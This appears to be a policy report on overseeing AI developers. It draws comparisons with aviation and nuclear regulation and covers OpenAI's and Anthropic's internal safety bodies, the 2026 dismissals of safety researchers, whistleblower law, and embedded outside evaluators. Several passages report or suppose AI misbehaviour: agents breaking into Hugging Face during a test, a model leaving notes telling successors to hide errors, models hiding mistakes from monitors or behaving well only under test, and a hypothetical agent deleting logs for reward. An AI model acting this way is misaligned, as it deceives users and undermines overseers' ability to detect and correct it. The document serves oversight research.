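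In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees with delegated authority said they had experienced undue pressure. Kroll and colleagues say business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities related to the new system. But the committee also criticised the FAA, whose managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. That problem would have remained even if the FAA had done every check itself.

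Congress kept delegation but restricted it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer employee who does delegated work, and supervisors who interfere face penalties. The FAA may not delegate certain safety findings until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. Manufacturers must also disclose details of systems that can take over a critical function without a pilot's command.

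The law did not remove the conflict of interest. It required an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegated staff and reduced the opportunities for retaliation against them. The panel found that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

Staff at AI developers are in a similar position when they find a problem shortly before a launch, and outsiders may know only what the company tells them. The MCAS case also shows why outside evaluators need to hear about late changes to a model, since approval of an earlier version may no longer apply.

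However, the FAA started from a much stronger position than most AI evaluators. It had detailed standards for what an aircraft must withstand, and could refuse to let an airliner carry passengers. A new airliner also takes years to develop, which gives engineers time to work through a dispute. AI has no comparable set of agreed standards, and a developer may release several models in a year. Aviation accidents are usually obvious and investigators can often find their causes, while an AI system's failures may go unnoticed or have several plausible causes.

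### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged companies to build nuclear power stations and regulated the stations' safety. By the early 1970s critics thought its promotion of nuclear power was weakening its regulation. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, some researchers at the commission's own laboratories questioned whether its safety rules were good enough.

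The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety in January 1975, while another agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and development. Safety was one reason for the change. Another was that President Nixon, after the oil embargo of 1973, wanted an agency that could license nuclear plants faster.

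The new regulator inherited many of the old commission's staff and rules. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny investigated and concluded that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the regulator. It also thought the regulator paid too much attention to licensing new plants and too little to the safety of those already running.

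This history can't show how safe nuclear power would have been without the split, but it does show that a new organisation can keep old habits. An AI evaluator staffed mainly by developers' former employees could have the same weakness, even with independent funding, because its staff may share the developers' ideas about which dangers matter.

The nuclear regulator has since shown that an industry can pay for its own oversight without choosing its inspectors. Fees from power companies and other licence holders cover most of its budget, much as a common fund paid Gujarat's auditors. A company that dislikes an inspector's report can't switch to a more lenient regulator.

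But this arrangement was easier to set up for reactors than it would be for AI. Inspectors can measure radiation and compare it with an agreed limit, and a plant runs for decades at a known address, so the regulator can station inspectors there. AI models change quickly and have no single site to inspect. Also, Congress was dividing a government agency, while the main conflict in AI is inside private companies. Moving a developer's safety staff into a separate company would give them more independence but no legal power over the developer.

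### Why regulators delegate

Regulators delegate mainly because manufacturers have the experts. The engineers who designed an aircraft's controls know which parts are unusual and which tests were difficult. To repeat all their work, a government would have to hire many people with the same skills, probably at lower pay, and those people would still need the manufacturer's help to understand a new design.

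Delegation has often worked. Flying on large airliners became much safer during decades when the FAA delegated a lot of certification. Better engines, training and accident investigation also helped, but the record is still strong evidence that self-assessment doesn't always lead to disaster. Congress apparently agreed, since it kept the system even after the 737 MAX crashes.

Delegation also lets a regulator concentrate on the most dangerous or unfamiliar parts of a design. An FAA engineer who spends a week confirming that ordinary cabin seats meet a familiar standard has one less week to examine software that can push the plane's nose down. This division of work failed on the 737 MAX, because MCAS, which was software of that kind, was new and powerful enough that the FAA should have examined it closely itself.

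A regulator can keep delegated checks honest by repeating only some of them. In Gujarat, re-checking a fifth of the readings was part of a package that removed most of the false reports. But the regulator there had colleges that could take the same measurements, and the power to close a plant. A government that let AI developers test their own models would need people able to repeat some of the tests, and the legal authority to act on the results.

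## Protecting safety work inside a developer

Like the Boeing employees who checked aircraft for the FAA, safety researchers at AI developers answer to managers who may not welcome bad news. Developers have tried several ways to protect safety work, but under each one somebody can still overrule the researchers.

### Reporting lines and the right to delay a release

Suppose a tester discovers two days before a launch that a model hides its mistakes from users. If her manager runs the product, she must warn the person whose launch it would delay. With a separate reporting line, she tells a head of safety, who answers to the chief executive or the board.

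This gets the warning past the product manager but doesn't require anyone to act on it. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats about an earlier warning at OpenAI. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers write that two employees told executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the warning reached executives who could act on it, and they rejected it.

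Safety staff have more power if they can delay a release than if they can only give their opinion. If they have a veto, the launch goes ahead unless they object in time, so a company can weaken the veto by giving them very few days to test. If the launch needs their sign-off, it waits until they are satisfied, and an executive who wants to go ahead has to overrule them openly. The testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o in 2025 had neither a veto nor a required sign-off.

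Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decisions. The board's role is therefore very important if the leaders reject the group's advice.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. As OpenAI (2024) described it, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. One of its four original members was Sam Altman, the chief executive, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions.

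Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. According to The Decoder, it holds the power to delay along with the full board, so there is some doubt about what would happen if the two disagreed. In an Associated Press interview that Fortune (2025) published, Kolter said the committee's job covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not just existential dangers.

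The committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the commercial company's directors. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, explains that the company must consider only its mission when it makes safety decisions. The committee can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release. Kolter testified during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had delayed releases.

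But the committee isn't fully separate from the company it oversees. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation and the commercial company had nearly the same directors. The committee also depends on senior managers to brief it about test results. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee's remit covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, which would include internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. To prevent such an accident, however, the committee would have needed to know about the weak monitoring before the test started.

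### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in September 2023. The trust is run by a small group of trustees who own no stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. Under the 2023 plan, that number would grow over time to a majority of the board.

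Shareholders in an ordinary company can replace directors who sacrifice profit for safety. The trust makes this harder, because the directors its trustees elect don't need investors' votes to keep their seats. The trustees can also remove a director they think has neglected safety.

However, the trustees don't run tests or approve launches. Replacing a director takes time, so it would do little to stop an imminent release. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic set the required supermajority to rise as the trust gained power, but the protection still depends on who holds the voting shares and whether they would act together. Both became more important once Anthropic's shares were on the stock market.

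### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

Boards could learn more about a company's problems if some employees worked for the board directly. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, the governance researcher Jonas Schuett applies to AI a model that banks and other large companies use to divide responsibility for risk.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how the three lines model might work at an AI developer. The first line is the engineers who build and run a test and are responsible for keeping its agents away from the internet. The second line is a risk or security team that writes the rules for isolating tests, advises the engineers and challenges their plans. The third line is internal audit, whose staff might pick 50 test environments at random, check whether each is really offline, and report the results to the board.

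Auditors can do this without approving launches or inventing safety methods. They check whether the other two lines work, and they should not inspect controls they designed. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett adds that auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. The tester with bad news could then tell someone who doesn't answer to the product's managers.

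Executives can still obstruct auditors by withholding records or cutting their budget, so the board should control the appointment, pay and dismissal of the chief auditor. Auditors usually compare a company's conduct with its own rules. This is a reasonable way to find out whether the company keeps its promises, but it could miss a gap in the rules, such as the lack of a sycophancy test for GPT-4o. Schuett acknowledges that there is little good evidence on how well the three-lines model works, and banks that used it still failed in the 2008 financial crisis.

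### Superalignment and the promise of computing power

Safety researchers also need computing power, and they compete for it with colleagues who train new models and serve customers. OpenAI tried to settle this competition in advance when it created the Superalignment team in July 2023, promising the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to work out within four years how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves.

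The promise was less clear than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. A fifth of that is 20 units, or five a year if the company spread it evenly over the four years. If OpenAI's total use later grew to 400 units a year, the team's five would be just over 1%. Someone who read the promise as a fifth of the company's computing at any given time would expect 80 units that year.

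The team apparently didn't get even the smaller amount. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that its share of compute never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this. But when Leike resigned that month, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported.

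Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team about ten months after creating it. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, responded that OpenAI needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match each new model, and that it was fine if this delayed releases.

OpenAI said it was redistributing the Superalignment team's work across the company. This may help safety researchers hear about problems sooner, because they can work beside the people training a model. But once the work is spread over many teams, it has no budget of its own, and a cut is harder to notice. Later in 2024 OpenAI created a mission alignment team to promote its aim of making AI benefit everyone, a much broader job than Superalignment's technical one. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven employees were moved to other teams.

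A developer could make a stronger promise by reserving a fixed share of each quarter's computing power for safety research, publishing how much its safety researchers used, and having internal auditors check the figure. It would also have to define safety research, because otherwise it could reach its target by counting work that makes a model more pleasant to use.

### The dismissals of October 2026

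On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three employees over their handling of sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which worked with Redwood Research to investigate the break-in.

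All three had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. Korbak and Balesni had also led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. By the summer of 2026 they were worried that new designs would let models reason without writing as much, which would make misbehaviour harder to catch.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, describes what happened next. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, whom METR had hired to help with the investigation. A week later OpenAI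 called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

The two sides have explained the dismissals in public statements and interviews.

| Subject | OpenAI | The former employees |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Repeated breaches of clear rules on sensitive information, not safety concerns | A pretext for punishing people who spoke up or worked with outsiders |
| Outside evaluators | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside group | Korbak says managers cited how he communicated with METR; Balesni says they cited talking too much to outside safety groups |
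| Signal | The company had not approved it, but it wasn't the only reason | Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI cited their disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a basic security practice |
| An executive's email | The access itself wasn't a problem | Wang says OpenAI gave this as its reason; she had asked for her old access to end, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |
| Confidential information | An investigation found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three described | None of them ever shared it with anyone outside |

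Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired the three or that talking to METR was part of Korbak's job. The company has not said publicly what information each of them mishandled, and the three say they never received a written explanation. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI punished a serious breach or used a minor one as an excuse. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said he believed the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. He may be right, but he was guessing at his managers' motives. Balesni later said part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

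OpenAI has legitimate reasons for some secrecy. Employers usually keep personnel matters private, and a model's design could be very valuable to a rival. The company said in its 9 October statement, reproduced in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns.

The secrecy does harm even if OpenAI was right to fire the three researchers. Employees who don't know what the three did can't know what to avoid, so their safest course is to say little to any evaluator. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders. In their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, regards those rules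 as an early test of the company's sincerity, since OpenAI would say it supported open discussion whether or not it did.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to stop working with METR, but that has not happened. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, although the terms limit what evaluators can publish from conversations with staff. The House Democrats had written to Altman on 29 October, asking for answers by 13 November. They wanted him to explain what the three had shared and with whom, and to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

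The case resembles one from 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says he had given the board a memo about weak security after a serious incident, and that the company told him he would have kept his job if he hadn't. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner also says the information OpenAI cited as a leak was not confidential. OpenAI denied that it fired him over his security concerns.

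### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American law written for staff in this position. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts or policies to prevent such reports. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

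An employee who sues must show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. If she wins, she can recover her lawyers' fees. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers at least quarterly.

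Most of the gaps concern who is reporting, to whom, and about what.

| Situation | Does SB 53 protect the person? |
|---|---|
| A safety researcher tells California's attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger | Yes, if she has reasonable cause to believe it is specific and substantial |
| She tells her manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Yes, on the same condition |
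| She tells METR or a journalist | No |
| A salesperson reports the same danger to the attorney general | No, because the law covers only employees responsible for managing serious safety risks |
| A contractor who tests models reports it | No, because he isn't an employee |
| A safety researcher reports that a chatbot invents refund policies | No, because the harm is too small |

California's general whistleblower law fills some of these gaps. It protects ordinary employees, including the salesperson, who report conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. But a developer can do something dangerous without breaking any law.

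SB 53 would therefore have given Korbak and Balesni little protection for their conversations with METR, even though OpenAI had assigned Korbak to the investigation. They could still argue that OpenAI punished them for their internal warnings. But they would have to show that those warnings described a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53, and general advice about how to design future models might not qualify.

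U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and members of both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports to Congress. It would also protect people who report a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody had broken a law. Neither the bill nor SB 53 specifically protects a researcher who takes her concerns to an outside evaluator. This gap matters more as evaluators start working inside developers.

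### Staying inside or leaving

Someone who worries about a developer's conduct can often accomplish more from inside the company. Balesni sent Greenblatt's proposal on keeping models' reasoning visible to an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, and discussed a similar proposal with a board member. Korbak pressed for METR to get more access to the company's records. An outsider could have published the same arguments but would have had trouble reaching the same people, and might not have known which records to ask for.

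The drawback is that the employer can limit what an insider says. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained in 2024 that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Research faces similar pressure. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* describes an economic researcher's complaint, which OpenAI denied. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but, as the leading developer, was also expected to take responsibility for outcomes.

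Beth Barnes chose to leave OpenAI after three years, and told Time that she had been one of its most openly critical employees. She thought she would be more comfortable and more effective arguing for safety from outside, partly because she wasn't good at office politics or at hiding disagreement. Her organisation, METR, has since tested models from several developers, which she couldn't have done as an employee of one of them. But METR needed OpenAI's permission to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that investigators from METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI's offices.

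People who leave can also speak to the public directly. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a warning that spread widely, and within days the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed slowing frontier development. He left partly because of METR's report on the break-in, and Korbak had helped METR from inside OpenAI, so staying and leaving can reinforce each other. But a former employee's knowledge goes out of date quickly when a company releases new models every few months. Former employees also may not be entirely free to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares.

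Paul Christiano, by contrast, went back to OpenAI after leaving in 2021. In between, he was one of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's first trustees and then worked on AI safety for the US government. In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, and became a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board. The next day he said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, as Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk if it "rises to the occasion".

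A commenter on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* disagreed with Christiano's decision to join, arguing that affiliation with OpenAI had made safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, behave with less integrity. This claim is hard to test because a researcher who softens her criticism to keep her influence can look the same as one who has honestly changed her mind. Christiano's public criticism on his second day is some evidence against the worry in his case. A board member also risks less by being blunt than a researcher whose manager can dismiss her.

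Staying therefore makes most sense for people who can change a decision or see evidence that outsiders can't. If a researcher's warnings have no effect and she could make most of them publicly without revealing secrets, she has less to lose by leaving. But if the employees most critical of the developer all leave, outside evaluators will have fewer people inside who are willing to tell them where to look.

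## Outside evaluators working inside developers

Until recently, most outside evaluators reached a model over the internet, tested it for a few days before its release and wrote up the results. In 2026 some began working in developers' offices. An embedded evaluator can study how a developer trains a model and uses it internally, and can question the staff involved. But the developer chooses whom to let in and negotiates the terms, so the arrangement's value depends heavily on the contract.

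### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

METR argued in January 2025 that pre-release testing is an inadequate basis for managing the risks of AI models, because models can be dangerous before public deployment. A later example was the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during one of OpenAI's own tests.

Apollo Research doubts that tests of a finished model can reliably detect scheming. One of its reasons is evaluation awareness, meaning that a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over. Apollo wants third parties to assess training runs by examining checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training), records of the model's attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received, and the developer's response to warning signs.

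Suppose a model starts hiding its mistakes halfway through training. The developer penalises the model whenever a monitoring program catches it doing this, and soon the program catches nothing. The model may have stopped hiding mistakes, or it may have learned to hide them from that program. A test of the finished model might give the same result in both cases. An outside evaluator with access to copies of the model saved during training could use a different monitor to compare the model before and after the penalty began, and would have a better chance of telling which had happened.

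Outsiders also have to trust a developer's procedures. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, after OpenAI said it had fixed a problem. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute had no way to check. Other safeguards are outside the model, and an evaluator with only API access can't check whether a test environment is offline or whether anyone reads a monitor's alerts overnight.

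In October 2026 METR published proposals for assessing developers from the inside. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that outsiders should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. This access would include training code and the developer's simulation tools. METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

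### The first visits

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, was an early step toward having outside evaluators work inside developers. METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. Some of METR's evidence came from the companies' own answers to a questionnaire.

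METR stated at the start of the report that, except where noted, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but without such a statement they couldn't tell whether the report was missing something crucial.

Evaluators with deeper access were not always freer to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model, a version without its guardrails, the model's raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication.

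After the July break-in, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated what OpenAI's agents had done. Mother Jones reports that they first had two days at OpenAI's offices and that OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR accepted no payment for the work.

About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, far more than the investigators could read. At one a minute, that would take nearly 1,170 hours, while three people working eight-hour days for six days have 144. The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and acknowledged in their report of 26 August that these had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The investigators could check the most important findings, but had no practical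 way to find everything the agents had overlooked.

OpenAI tried a longer visit at about the same time. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they had an escort and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

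OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact that summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose its redactions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. METR had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year, so both companies had already worked with outside evaluators when their chief executives promised something more ambitious.

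### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers embed third-party evaluators, coordinate the pace of development across the industry, and work towards global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators whether or not its rivals did. Sam Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would do it too, and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

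That phrase leaves a lot unspecified. A payroll clerk and an alignment researcher are both employees, but only the researcher can inspect a training run. Most employees can also message their colleagues freely, which may be as useful to an evaluator as access to code. No ordinary employee can publish what she finds, so a company could give an evaluator all the access she asks for and still prevent her from telling the public anything.

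Publication soon became a point of dispute. Reuters reported, in a story carried by CNA, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open in negotiations.

### The evaluators' own conditions

Six days after the pledges, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems, published an open letter with more than 100 signatures. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five requirements.

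| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Independence | The evaluator has full editorial control and no other significant business with the developer. The developer doesn't own or govern it, and no payment depends on its findings |
| Different viewpoints | The developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report disagreements |
| Transparency | Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the board. Redactions are time-limited and protect only critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security |
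| Protection from retaliation | Evaluators have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and can count on funding even after an unflattering report |
| Access | Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and offices as senior staff doing comparable work, and can talk to staff one to one. Customers' and other third parties' sensitive data is an exception |

The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio. Evaluators stand to benefit from asking developers to hire or admit them, but the conditions also restrict evaluators, especially the condition on other business with the developer.

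The transparency condition has a possible loophole, because a developer could describe almost any detail of its training as intellectual property. The letter doesn't name anyone to settle disputes over whether an interest is "critical".

The Forum cites AEF-1, the voluntary standard for third-party evaluations, as an example of how to turn such conditions into standard terms. Early users include Transluce, SecureBio and METR, which applied it to the Frontier Risk Report. The Forum acknowledges that far more work is needed before embedded evaluators are effective.

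### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October and OpenAI followed on 16 November. Anthropic has three tiers of access, while OpenAI negotiated four separate agreements.

| Arrangement | Subject and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier: SecureBio | A narrow investigation, such as one chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
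| Anthropic, second tier | More information than the first tier | Needs no approval; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier: six METR staff | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, with access similar to its risk assessment teams' | Similar to the second tier; Anthropic has no veto |
| OpenAI: six Apollo staff for four months | Whether models try to undermine their controls; agreed models, periods, questions and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |
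| OpenAI: METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is under discussion | Under OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments |
| OpenAI: Transluce, for six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; approved models, documents and staff | Conclusions for OpenAI and the public |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

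METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to the Forum's conditions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that the six researchers have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

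METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. The Forum accepts the exception for customer data. Withholding the architecture could matter for safety, because it can affect how much of a model's reasoning people can read. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had been worried about this. METR might be able to measure the effect from the model's behaviour, but it would have more trouble predicting what reasoning people will be unable to read in the next design.

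OpenAI's agreements cover more organisations but give each one a smaller area to study. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's terms for METR, under which METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the selected training run. Its access includes checkpoints, training records and monitoring results, but it can't follow a suspicious pattern into another run without a new agreement. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

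Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task). Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. That study could be the most revealing part of the programme, because outsiders have seen many test results but know little about how executives weigh them against a launch date.

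Goodfire has a different role. It specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't in a good position to judge models it has helped to fix.

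METR takes no payment from either company for such work. OpenAI's standing offer to pay outside assessors wouldn't break the Forum's rule as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings.

The new arrangements give evaluators much more time than the July investigation did. If Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, they will have about 500 working days between them, while the July investigators had 18 on site. But Apollo's agreement shows that a developer can control what an evaluator learns without shortening the visit.

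### How an Apollo finding would reach the public

Apollo will assess four claims about OpenAI's models. One is that training did not give the models an incentive for *subversion*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines subversion as attempts by models to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. There is already some reason to investigate this claim, because GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

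For this claim, OpenAI will let Apollo query checkpoints and give it relevant code, data, and reinforcement learning records with the available reasoning and rewards. It will also provide records of the changes it made during training and the behaviour its monitors flagged, computing power for Apollo's own tests, and researchers who can explain the context. Apollo can use this evidence only for the models, periods and questions in the agreement. OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

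In a hypothetical case, Apollo studies a coding agent's training run and finds that the agent deleted its error log in 40 of 2,000 sampled attempts at various tasks. Apollo then compares attempts at the same tasks and finds that those with a deletion earned an average reward of 0.8, while the others earned 0.5. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that precedes a high reward more common, so training may have been teaching the agent to delete logs.

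Apollo then gives the same tasks to three checkpoints. The earliest deletes the log in 0.1% of attempts, the next in 1% and the latest in 4%. Apollo would expect this rise if training encouraged the behaviour, but it still has to read the agent's reasoning to find out whether the agent was hiding errors or tidying files.

An engineer on OpenAI's approved list then tells Apollo that another run had the same problem and that a manager decided not to fix it. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. Either OpenAI must formally confirm it, which the agreement calls an attestation, or Apollo must establish it independently, which may be impossible if the other run is outside the agreed scope. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

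Before publication, OpenAI asks Apollo to remove the reward formula because a competitor could copy it. The formula is also Apollo's best evidence for why deleting logs was rewarded. Apollo can still publish its conclusion that this run encouraged subversion and explain how the redaction affects readers' ability to check it, but readers will have to trust Apollo for part of the evidence.

Apollo would also need to word a clean result carefully. If it found no deletions in 2,000 randomly chosen attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% under the 3/n rule, or 15,000 deletions in 10 million attempts. Apollo could report that it had found no sign of the problem, but it could not confirm OpenAI's claim outright.

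The agreed scope is the restriction readers are least likely to notice, because a training run that Apollo never saw leaves no redaction in the report. Apollo's main protection is its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls meta-transparency. It plans to list the questions it couldn't assess, and that list deserves as much attention as the findings.

### Approved staff lists

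Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects to the assessors' narrow scope and limited contact with staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. She values interviews because employees can point out what evaluators are missing.

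Two employees reportedly warned OpenAI's executives about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator who could read internal messages might have found that warning, but one who could speak only to approved staff would have needed OpenAI to include the right people.

Apollo can suggest names, but OpenAI chooses who goes on the list. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees therefore can't raise concerns privately through Apollo, and few are likely to try after the October dismissals. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats those dismissals as evidence of the dangers of self-policing.

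OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for obtaining official statements about what they learn informally. A company has reason to check an engineer's casual remark before it appears in a report, since she may be wrong or not know all the facts. But OpenAI could correct mistakes after a private conversation, so it doesn't need to know beforehand who is talking to whom.

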